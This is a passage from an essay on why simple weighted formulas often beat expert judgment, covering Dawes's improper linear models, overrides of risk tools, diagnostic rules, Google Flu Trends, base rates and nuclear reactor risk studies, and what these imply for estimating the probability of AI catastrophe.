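In 1971 Dawes, like Goldberg, argued that these models succeed because they extract the sound principles that experts apply inconsistently. He attributed the inconsistency to headaches, boredom or the strength of the last application the expert had read. A year later he said "I was wrong" about this explanation, in a talk published as *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972).

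He had wondered whether the expert's weights mattered at all, and asked a research assistant to try random ones. The assistant scaled every cue so that a higher value predicted a higher outcome. For each cue, the computer drew a number from a bell curve centred on zero, dropped any minus sign and used the result as the weight. It built 10,000 such formulas for each data set.

Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the results in 1974, and Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports them for five studies. An improper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights nobody has fitted to the outcomes. These are the correlations with the outcome:

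| Prediction | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by Oregon faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
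| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The psychosis row uses Goldberg's data. In the two grades studies, students at Illinois and Oregon predicted the first-year grades of the same 90 graduate students from ten cues, including test scores and ratings by peers. The faculty ratings were of 111 graduate students at Oregon, and the cues were a test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college. In the ellipse experiment, people learned to estimate a value that the experimenters had calculated from each ellipse's size, shape and greyness.

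Formulas with random weights predicted more accurately than the judges in four studies and equally well in the fifth. In three of the five, they also predicted more accurately than the models of the judges. If an expert's weights are no better than random ones, the model's advantage over the expert comes from using sensible cues, giving each the correct sign and adding them up the same way every time, not from the expert's knowledge of how much each cue matters.

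Equal weights did better still, and in three studies they beat the fitted weights. With few cases, fitted weights pick up chance patterns that don't carry over to new cases, and those studies tested the fitted weights on new cases. According to Dawes, fitting is worthwhile only with at least 15 or 20 cases per cue, and the grades data had nine.

The table is less broad than it looks, because both grades rows use the same 90 students. The 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee comes from only 23 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale. In the psychosis study, which has by far the most cases, equal weights were clearly worse than fitted ones.

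### Why the weights matter so little

Suppose the best formula for some outcome is 2X + Y, where X and Y are uncorrelated cues on the same scale. Someone who wrongly uses equal weights gets X + Y. The correlation between the two formulas is

(2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (√(2² + 1²) × √(1² + 1²)) = 3 / √10 = 0.95

This is the G of the lens model. If the best formula has a correlation of 0.80 with the outcome, the equal-weight version has a correlation of 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. Even a formula with the weights backwards, X + 2Y, has a G of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.64 with the outcome. The error matters even less when the cues are positively correlated. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the backwards formula has a G of 0.93.

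A formula's accuracy barely falls as its weights move away from the best ones, which decision theorists call a flat maximum. An expert who knows roughly what matters will choose weights that are nearly as accurate as the best ones, and so will almost anybody else who knows whether each factor raises or lowers the predicted outcome.

Adding up several weak cues also helps more than one might expect. If k cues each have a correlation of v with the outcome and an average correlation of c with each other, their equal-weight sum has a correlation of

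kv / √(k + k(k − 1)c)

If four cues each correlate 0.3 with the outcome (v) and 0.2 with one another (c), their sum correlates 1.2 / √6.4 = 0.47 with the outcome, because the errors of the separate cues partly cancel. If the cues largely repeat each other, with c = 0.8, the sum's correlation with the outcome is only 0.33. Equal weights must beat the average random formula for the same reason. Averaging all the random formulas produces the equal-weight formula, and the average of several positive predictors is more accurate than a typical one of them.

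Dawes's best-known example predicts how well a couple gets along by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. In data from 42 couples, 28 of the 30 happy ones had sex more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy ones argued more often than they had sex. The formula's correlation with happiness ratings was 0.40 in an Oregon study of 27 participants and 0.81 in a Texas study of 28 couples. The Texas couples rated their happiness after counting how often they had sex and argued, which may have influenced the ratings. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, mentions a woman who decided to file for divorce after doing this count.

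### Choosing the cues and their direction

Every formula in Dawes's table depended on someone who knew which cues to include and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes and Corrigan thought the whole skill was picking the right variables, because after that one only has to add them up. Dawes thought people, and especially experts, are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it.

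The choice of cues affected how well simple formulas did on Goldberg's patients. A sum of all 11 questionnaire scores with equal weights had a correlation of 0.34 with the diagnosis. A formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others, again with equal weights, reached 0.44, almost as good as the fitted formula. But earlier research on known diagnoses had shown which five scores to use.

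Getting a cue's direction wrong is much worse than getting its weight wrong. If the best formula is 2X + Y and someone uses X − Y instead of X + Y, G falls from 0.95 to 0.32 and accuracy from 0.76 to 0.25. People agree that a higher test score predicts better grades, but they disagree about the direction of several plausible cues for AI risk. A run of AI accidents could mean that a catastrophe is closer, or it could frighten governments into acting in time. Publishing an AI model's weights makes misuse easier but also lets more researchers look for flaws.

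The direction of each cue's relationship to the outcome also has to stay the same whatever values the other cues take. Dawes calls this a conditionally monotone relationship and argues that weighted sums approximate any such relationship well, even a curved one. In the ellipse experiment, the experimenters calculated the values by multiplying pairs of features, and the equal-weight sum still correlated 0.97 with them. Measurement errors make sums fit even better. For example, if an outcome happens only when two cues both pass a threshold, measuring the cues imperfectly blurs the sharp change from "no" to "yes" into something closer to a straight line.

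An AI catastrophe might need several conditions at once, so some people multiply probabilities for separate steps. Adding up warning signs could still rank situations by danger tolerably well, as long as each sign always indicates greater danger.

Dawes thought equal weights were useful even where nobody can measure the outcome. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to a hollow-point bullet, which they said would stop attackers more reliably, but opponents said it would cause worse injuries. The policymakers told Hammond and Adelman that they cared about stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. They found a bullet that stopped people better than the standard one and was less likely to injure them, and all sides accepted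 it.

Hammond and Adelman's bullet study is probably the closest of Dawes's examples to AI risk, because experts judged the parts and a simple rule combined them. It also shows the method's limits, because Hammond and Adelman only had to choose the best bullet from a set in which all but eight were clearly worse than another. They did not need to know the probability that a given bullet would kill a bystander.

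Almost all the evidence for improper models consists of correlations, which don't measure whether the predicted values are accurate. If someone doubled every prediction, or added 20 points to each, the correlation with the outcome would be the same. Dawes defended the measure because most social decisions are choices between options, so only the ranking matters. That is a fair defence for admitting students, and it would be fair for comparing two AI safety policies. But a p(doom) has to be right in absolute terms, and an equal-weight index provides only a ranking.

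### When intuition deserves trust

Some experts do have reliable intuitions. The psychologist Gary Klein has studied them in settings such as firefighting and intensive care, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgment. The two worked together to settle when each of them was right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that the quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities.

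The second condition usually means long practice with prompt and clear feedback. A fire commander who misreads a burning building finds out within minutes, and over a career sees hundreds of fires that follow the same physical laws. But a parole interviewer may never hear what happened to the people they interviewed.

In the lens model, a regular environment has a high Re, and learning raises G and Rs. But feedback doesn't always produce learning. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people improved with practice and when told how the cues related to the outcome, but that telling them the outcomes did not measurably help. However, the amateurs who predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS had been told their results, which suggests that outcome feedback can help, so the type of task probably matters.

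Expert judgment about AI catastrophe meets neither condition. Experts have never seen an AI catastrophe, so they can't have learned which signs come before one, and people who work on AI don't agree that its future follows regular patterns. Experts' confidence is therefore weak evidence, both for Hubinger's figure and for LeCun's doubts.

Formulas beat parole interviewers, and took over from them, because feedback on parole decisions existed but was late and scattered. A formula can use feedback that never reaches the expert, as long as somebody records it. Human extinction has no past results to collect, so a statistician would lack feedback just as the expert does, and the success of formulas in parole is not a reason to let one take over here.

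A low Re would also make both formulas and experts less accurate. If chance events largely decide whether a catastrophe happens, even a formula with perfect weights would predict poorly. A formula with equal weights would at least apply the same rule to every scenario, but experts would still have to choose the cues and decide whether each one raises or lowers the risk.

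## Where formulas have lost to experts or failed outright

A formula can use only the cues built into it. In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), Meehl imagined a sociologist who uses a professor's age, academic subject and introversion score to predict whether the professor will go to the cinema tonight. The equation gives a probability of 90%. If the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken a leg, no sensible sociologist would stick with the equation.

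The equation leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that none of the 750 people in the data of Meehl's sociologist had one, so the sociologist couldn't estimate a weight for them. The sociologist doesn't need a weight, because everyone knows that people with newly broken legs tend to stay at home. Psychologists now call a case a "broken-leg case" when a person can see a rare, decisive fact that the formula does not include. Experts had extra data in seven of the eight studies in which they beat formulas, so some of those studies may have involved such facts.

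Meehl advised overriding a formula when the situation is "as clear as a broken leg", and otherwise "very, very seldom". He and Grove later explained why a broken leg is such a good reason. An X-ray can settle whether the leg is broken, hardly anyone disputes that a broken leg limits movement, it does so for practically everybody, and the conclusion needs no doubtful theory. A therapist's hunch about a patient's hidden hostility meets none of these conditions. Meehl also said that mostly we will use our heads anyway because there is no formula, and anyone forecasting an AI catastrophe is in that position.

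A formula can fail this way whenever the past cases lack a decisive fact that someone can see and interpret. Engineers have also left decisive causes out of their models of accident risk. Someone who dismisses the record of earlier feared technologies because AI may become smarter than people is treating that possibility as a decisive fact, like the broken leg. They may be right, but informed people dispute the claim, and it depends on a theory about what such a machine would do, so it is much less clear than a broken leg on an X-ray.

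### Broken legs that are not there

Anyone allowed to overrule a formula has to decide which cases are exceptions. Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, accepted that every patient is unique and that a fixed rule will therefore make mistakes, some of them serious. But clinicians don't know which predictions are mistaken, so their changes will correct some predictions and make others wrong.

Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions for 1,000 people. Ten have the equivalent of a broken leg, and the formula is wrong about all of them. It is right about 80% of the rest. An expert spots and corrects all ten exceptions, but also wrongly treats 50 other people as exceptions. Reversing those 50 predictions spoils 40 correct ones and fixes ten wrong ones. Overall, the expert makes 20 more mistakes than the formula. The expert would beat the formula only with 16 or fewer false exceptions.

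Bail judges provide some of the best evidence on what happens when experts can overrule a formula. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where judges see an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release each defendant before trial and can overrule it. Some judges overrule it because they are stricter or more lenient, so the researchers compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They couldn't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they estimated it by using the court's almost random assignment of cases to judges and the large differences in how many people judges release.

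The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 15%. When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did worse than a coin flip would have.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and, for defendants who looked similar on paper, overruled the algorithm about as often. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also reacted more to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more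 low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

Some judges can recognize exceptional cases in which a formula should be overruled, but Angelova and colleagues could identify those judges only because the court recorded what happened to thousands of defendants. If two AI researchers raise their p(doom) after the same alarming incident, there is no such record to show whether either was right to do so.

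Probation officers can also overrule a formula. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) examined 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. Officers score each person on 15 risk factors, and the total places the person in one of four risk levels. Officers can change the level with a supervisor's approval. They did so for 10.6% of people, nearly always raising it. Within two years, police had arrested 15.0% of the people whose levels officers changed, compared with 18.9% of the whole group. The changed levels predicted arrests less well than the original ones.

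That comparison is a little unfair to the officers. About 45% of the overrides followed a policy on sex offenders, and an officer may want to watch someone closely because a new crime would be especially serious, even if unlikely. Closer supervision might also have prevented some crimes. But Cohen and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 58,524 federal assessments, in which people with overrides reoffended at about the same rate as others at their original risk level, so the officers' judgment seems to have added nothing to the prediction.

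Excessive caution can't explain all of these results. In a Canadian study by Guay and Parent, officers lowered the risk level more often than they raised it, and their changes made the predictions for those people worse. McCafferty found that overrides made predictions only slightly worse for 11,008 young offenders in Ohio, and the difference could have been due to chance. Angelova and colleagues cite research that found doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because doctors know when the guidelines don't apply.

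Overriding a formula is most likely to do harm when a case has many striking details and the person making the decision rarely learns which of them mattered, and both conditions are true of AI risk.

### Rules that were no better than doctors

In medicine, formulas often have no advantage over doctors' judgment. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies that tested a statistical rule and doctors' judgment on the same patients. The rule also had to be tested on patients who had not been used to build it. The studies made 46 comparisons across 13 conditions, including blood clots, throat infections and broken ankles.

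They used two measures. One was the share of patients that each method cleared, or classified as free of the disease. A higher share spares more people further tests. The other was the share of cleared patients who had the disease after all. In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of cases, and in nine of those the rule cleared more people. The rule missed more cases in eight comparisons and fewer in only two. In those two it sent more healthy people for further tests, so no rule did better than the doctors on both measures.

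Much of this comes down to thresholds. Any method that sorts people into "ill" and "well" needs a cut-off, and moving the cut-off catches more illness at the price of more false alarms, or the reverse. One of the studies, by Attia and colleagues, tested a scoring rule for streptococcal throat infection on 587 children:

| Method | Infected children identified | Uninfected children cleared |
| --- | --- | --- |
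| Doctors | 72% | 60% |
| Rule, clearing only children who score 0 | 99% | 5% |
| Rule, clearing children who score up to 3 | 18% | 97% |

The rule's scores are the same in both rows, but it looks far safer than the doctors with one cut-off and far more dangerous with the other. A fair comparison needs cut-offs that are about equally strict. In a study of 607 patients with suspected clots in the lungs, doctors identified 54% of the clots and cleared 76% of the other patients. A standard score did about as well at the cut-off closest to the doctors' own, identifying 59% and clearing 78%.

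The review's evidence could be biased towards either the rules or the doctors. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. In many, the researchers who worked out the rule's answer may already have known the diagnosis, which would favour the rule. In some of the ankle and throat studies, the doctors knew that every patient would get an X-ray or a throat swab anyway, so they could clear people without much worry. Doctors can decide quite differently when their decisions have consequences. In a randomised trial that Sanders and colleagues cite, emergency doctors X-rayed 99.6% of patients with ankle injuries when they used their own judgment and 79% when they followed a rule. Many of the reviewed studies were also small (one had 18 patients) and could easily have missed a real difference.

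Even so, emergency doctors, unlike parole interviewers, often find out within hours or days whether they were right. In many of the studies they had also filled in a form that listed the important symptoms, which gave them part of the help that a formula provides. A formula will probably add little wherever experts know the right cues, check them every time and get quick feedback. Forecasters of AI catastrophe don't get that feedback, so the doctors' success gives them little reason to trust their own intuition.

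The problem of thresholds does carry over to AI risk. Two people who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% may describe it differently, one calling AI dangerous and the other calling the fear exaggerated, because they differ about how much risk justifies alarm. If they each give a percentage, they can see that they agree about the risk and disagree about what to do.

### A changed world

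A formula fitted to past cases depends on its cues keeping the same relationship to the outcome. Google Flu Trends is the standard example of what happens when that relationship changes. Google launched it in 2008 to use searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. The official figures, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), came out a week or two late. Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in 2009. They started with 50 million common search terms and kept the 45 that together best matched the CDC's past figures. On later data set aside for testing, their estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

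When swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, outside the usual season, Google Flu Trends largely missed it. Google revised the formula, but *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer and colleagues, found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figures. Google stopped publishing them in 2015.

Lazer and colleagues suspected two causes. First, Google's engineers had searched 50 million terms for matches to 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to fit by accident or because they also peaked in winter. The engineers had removed searches about high-school basketball for this reason. Second, Google kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, which could increase flu searches even if no more people were ill.

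Flu Trends lost to a much simpler formula, not to an expert. Lazer and colleagues estimated flu levels from the CDC's own delayed figures and the time of year, with an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Flu Trends. Adding the Flu Trends estimates to the simple formula reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches did contain useful information. The failure is a reason to prefer simple formulas and to keep checking them, but it is not evidence for intuition.

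A formula can also fail when people use it somewhere new. Epic, a company that sells electronic health records, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

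*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Andrew Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an accuracy of 0.63. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, and the model gave no alert in 67% of these. It gave alerts in 18% of all stays, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Doctors were already treating most of the patients it identified correctly, and it flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time in only 183 cases.

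Part of the gap arose because Epic had relied partly on billing codes to decide who had sepsis, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. The model's predictions may also have reflected doctors' own suspicions, because its inputs included things that doctors order when they are worried. When Fahad Kamran and colleagues tested it again at Michigan in 2024, using only predictions made before doctors had begun to act, its accuracy fell to roughly chance.

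A formula is likely to fail, as Flu Trends and Epic's model did, when the process behind the outcome, or the way people measure it, changes after the formula is fitted. Such changes are unusually likely with AI, because the systems change every few months and developers who know which tests feed into a risk index may train their models to pass them. Google's own changes similarly affected the searches it was counting. Anyone who builds such an index would have to keep comparing it with outcomes, but could do so only for smaller incidents.

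### Weak cues

More data and more sophisticated methods don't always improve predictions, even when conditions stay the same. In the Fragile Families Challenge, Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave research teams data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables about each, covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. They could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers kept back some of the rest for the final test.

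The results appeared in 2020 as *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The organisers scored each of the 160 teams with this formula:

R² = 1 − (sum of the squared errors) / (sum of the squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting the average for every family scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best of the complex models did only slightly better than a simple model the organisers had fitted with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status, and the same outcome (or something close to it) when the child was nine.

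The teams used very different techniques, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The teams tended to be wrong about the same families. This suggests that the data lacked the information needed to predict those outcomes, or that the outcomes depended on events that hadn't happened yet.

These scores are not unusually bad for a formula. An R² of 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, which was enough to beat the parole interviewers in Pennsylvania, and an R² of 0.2 corresponds to about 0.45, close to the result of Goldberg's fitted formula. Nobody asked experts to compete in the Fragile Families Challenge, so the challenge doesn't show whether a social worker who knew the families would have done better.

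Predictions will be this weak wherever the outcome depends mainly on later events or on things that nobody has measured, and the best forecast will then stay close to the average. This was tolerable in the Challenge, because predicting the average grade for every child would have produced squared errors only about 25% larger than the best team's. A forecaster of AI catastrophe with equally weak cues has no known average to use.

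### Rare outcomes

When an outcome is rare, using even a good test can lead to more mistakes than always predicting that the outcome won't happen. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a psychological test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone. They complained that researchers almost never reported base rates, so readers usually couldn't tell whether a test met this standard.

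Meehl gave a numerical example the following year. A test identifies 85% of psychotic patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others. In a clinic where 10% of patients are psychotic, these are the results for 1,000 patients:

| Method | 100 psychotic patients | 900 other patients | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the test | 85 identified, 15 missed | 765 cleared, 135 false alarms | 150 |
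| Always say "no" | 100 missed | 900 cleared | 100 |

The test is right 85% of the time, but someone who never looks at a patient and always says "no" is right 90% of the time. If P is the base rate, h the share of true cases that the test identifies and f the share of other people it wrongly flags, the test reduces errors only if

P × h > (1 − P) × f, which means P > f / (h + f)

Here the base rate would have to be above 0.15 / (0.85 + 0.15) = 15%. Even improving a test can increase the number of errors. Meehl imagined a change that identifies another 20% of schizophrenic patients but raises the false-alarm rate by five percentage points. If 100 of the 1,000 patients are schizophrenic, the change identifies 20 more of them but adds 45 false alarms.

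When a condition is rare, a real test can be right less often than always saying "no". *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016) uses data on a scale from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a widely used questionnaire. Where 45% of people had the condition, the scale was right 82% of the time, compared with 55% for always saying "no". Where only 16% had it, the scale with the same cut-off was right 74% of the time, compared with 84% for always saying "no".

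The test in Meehl's example makes yes-or-no answers less accurate, but it improves probability estimates. Before the test, each patient has a 10% chance of being psychotic. After a positive result the chance is 85 / (85 + 135) = 39%, and after a negative one it is 15 / (15 + 765) = 2%. A forecaster who gives these percentages has an average Brier score of 0.067 (lower is better), compared with 0.090 for someone who says 10% for everyone. This improvement in probability estimates is one of the better arguments for putting numbers on rare risks.

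A forecaster needs the base rate, though, to turn a warning sign into a probability. In another of Vrieze's examples, a test identifies 87.5% of people with a disease and wrongly flags 10% of people without it. A positive result means a 74% chance of disease in a clinic where a quarter of patients have it, but only an 8% chance where one in a hundred do. Two people could agree on how strongly an AI incident points towards catastrophe and still end up this far apart because they started from different base rates, and they have no equivalent of clinic records to show which base rate is right.

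A simple count of errors also treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Meehl thought this was usually reasonable when describing a patient's traits, but not always for a diagnosis or a prognosis. In his example, using the test avoids 85 missed cases and causes 135 false alarms, so it is worth using if a missed case is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Vrieze makes the same point with a patient who has a 1% risk of suicide. Admitting the patient lowers the expected harm if a suicide is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary hospital stay, but raises it if a suicide is 2.25 times as bad.

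If a forecaster must answer yes or no and every error counts the same, always saying "no" will beat a valid test whenever the outcome is rarer than f / (h + f), where h is the test's hit rate and f is its false-alarm rate. "No" has been right about human extinction every year so far. But advanced AI is recent, and humanity would probably survive ten years even if the annual risk were one in a hundred (0.99¹⁰, or about 90%). A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety needs to know whether the annual risk is closer to one in a hundred or one in a million.

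## How calculated risks of rare accidents compared with what happened

Since the early years of nuclear power, engineers have been estimating the probability of accidents that have never happened. In 1953 the head of statistics at Hanford, where General Electric ran reactors that made plutonium for American nuclear weapons, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each, and combining them. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that General Electric found within eight months that it couldn't get realistic figures, partly because nobody could imagine all the ways a reactor might fail. When the Atomic Energy Commission asked for probabilities in 1957, some experts refused to give any because a number would imply that the probability could be calculated.

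Other engineers did publish probability estimates, and reactors and rockets have since run long enough to check them. These comparisons are the closest available test of explicit estimates for events without precedent.

### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a leaking pipe, and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of cooling, and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. If two independent faults must both occur, the engineer multiplies their probabilities. If either fault alone is enough, the engineer adds the probabilities and subtracts the small chance that both occur.

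Suppose a reactor has a leak once in 100 years. Two backup pumps are then supposed to start. Each fails one time in 100, and either one is enough to cool the reactor. Both send water through the same valve, which sticks one time in 10,000. If cooling fails, the operators fail to restore it in time one time in ten. Now suppose that one pump failure in ten comes from a maintenance mistake that disables both pumps.

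| | Pumps fail independently | A tenth of pump failures have a shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both pumps fail | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108 |
| Cooling fails (both pumps, or the valve) | 0.0002 | 0.00118 |
| The core melts, per year | 0.01 × 0.0002 × 0.1, or 1 in 5 million | 0.01 × 0.00118 × 0.1, or 1 in 850,000 |

Each pump still fails one time in 100, so records of individual pumps would look the same in both columns. But the shared cause makes the loss of both pumps 11 times as likely and a melted core six times as likely. The more backups a system has, the larger the error from ignoring shared causes. In 1965 a contractor reported to the Atomic Energy Commission that the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before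 an accident. The Commission decided that the contractor had not dealt properly with shared causes, and it never published the report.

People who model AI misuse, such as Murray, Barrett and colleagues in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), also use these trees, but they have nothing equivalent to the pump records for many of the steps.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a much larger attempt. More than 50 people worked on it for three years. Meanwhile, Congress moved reactor regulation to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the work as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The study put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, give or take a factor of five (one in 4,000 to one in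 100,000).

To make the estimate, the team used failure records for some parts, records from other industries for others, and engineers' judgment where it had neither. In 1977 the NRC asked seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the result. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, accepted this use of judgment. They pointed out that the final odds at a racecourse are also opinions, yet match race results well over time. They also noted that nobody on Rasmussen's team had guessed the overall chance of a core melt. The engineers had judged single steps, mostly of a kind they had seen before. Lewis and colleagues worried more about steps nobody had experience of, such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting.

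Reactor risk studies estimated the probability of each step in an accident separately, whereas Hubinger and Hinton each judged the probability of AI catastrophe as a whole. Most of the steps to an AI catastrophe are more like the failure of a reactor's pressure vessel, for which there is little data, than the failure of its pumps, which is well recorded.

Lewis and colleagues criticised the statistics much more harshly. Their worst example concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they drop into the core. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. One rod fails about one time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three, it is 10⁻⁶. The team had no evidence to settle which figure was right, so it multiplied the two and took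 the square root, which gave 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average would have been 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind" and that they would rather have had a range than a single number.

By then, operating experience provided a check on Rasmussen's estimate for the whole shutdown system. Engineers testing a reactor in Germany had found its emergency shutdown system out of order. NRC staff had used that one event in 659 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) to calculate how often a shutdown system would fail. Under the assumptions that Lewis and colleagues used, the chance of failure when needed was about six in 100,000, four or five times Rasmussen's estimate. An error of that size is not terrible, but it would use up nearly all of the factor of five that Rasmussen's team had allowed for error in the final answer.

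The reviewers concluded that the methods were sound and that the NRC should use them more. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were sure the team had "greatly understated" its uncertainty. Lewis answered "That's exactly right" when the interviewer in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, asked whether this meant the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were.

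The industry's side was more confident. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* agreed that the error range was too narrow, by a factor of 13, but concluded that the risk estimate was most likely 12 times too high and at worst a little under four times too low.

In January 1979 the NRC announced that it did not consider the overall risk figure reliable, according to WISE International, an antinuclear group. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania came two months later.

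### Three core melts

At Three Mile Island a relief valve opened, as it should have, and then stuck. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut while coolant escaped for more than two hours. They also cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the core would have survived if the operators had not cut the supply.

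Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had calculated that small leaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences. The Lewis review complained in 1978 that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. The President's Commission concluded from the study's probabilities that an accident like Three Mile Island "should have been expected" in the 400 or so reactor-years that American plants had run.

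That presumably refers to the leak. It can't refer to the melted core, since 400 reactor-years at one in 20,000 per reactor-year gives only a 2% chance of one. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) attributes the melting mainly to the control room's inadequate instruments, which Rasmussen's team had not included. So the team had identified the right kind of accident but missed the reason it became serious. A regulator who had used the study's ranking of dangers would still have been better prepared than one who ignored the study because its total was unreliable.

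By 2014 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three accidents with core melts: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate Rasmussen's team predicted. Their estimate implied 0.75 accidents over the period, and if it had been exactly right, the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. But the observed rate was just inside the range the team gave.

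The comparison is rough, since there could easily have been one accident or six, by chance, instead of three. The team studied two American reactors in detail and applied the results to about 100, while Chernobyl was a Soviet design and Fukushima was in Japan. Benjamin and colleagues note that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years. That is a rate of one in 2,000, which is ten times the prediction and outside the range. They count only Fukushima as a kind of accident the analysts had understood. One such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction, although a single event can't confirm much. Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis review, said decades later that the study's frequencies for individual accident sequences were "more or less right". The study seems to have underestimated the risk mainly because of what the team left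 out.

Even so, an estimate four to ten times too low is a respectable result for an accident that no commercial reactor had ever had. The contractor's 1965 estimates were at least 20,000 times too low. Science Applications wrongly thought that Rasmussen's figure was probably too high.

### The Space Shuttle

In the 1960s, NASA calculated the risks of its Apollo missions to the Moon. Its analysts used worst-case values for the reliability of the parts, and multiplying these together produced such a small chance of success that nobody believed it. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, say that the experience discouraged NASA from making such calculations. A few years later, its staff were quoting failure rates of one in 100,000 or one in a million with little justification.

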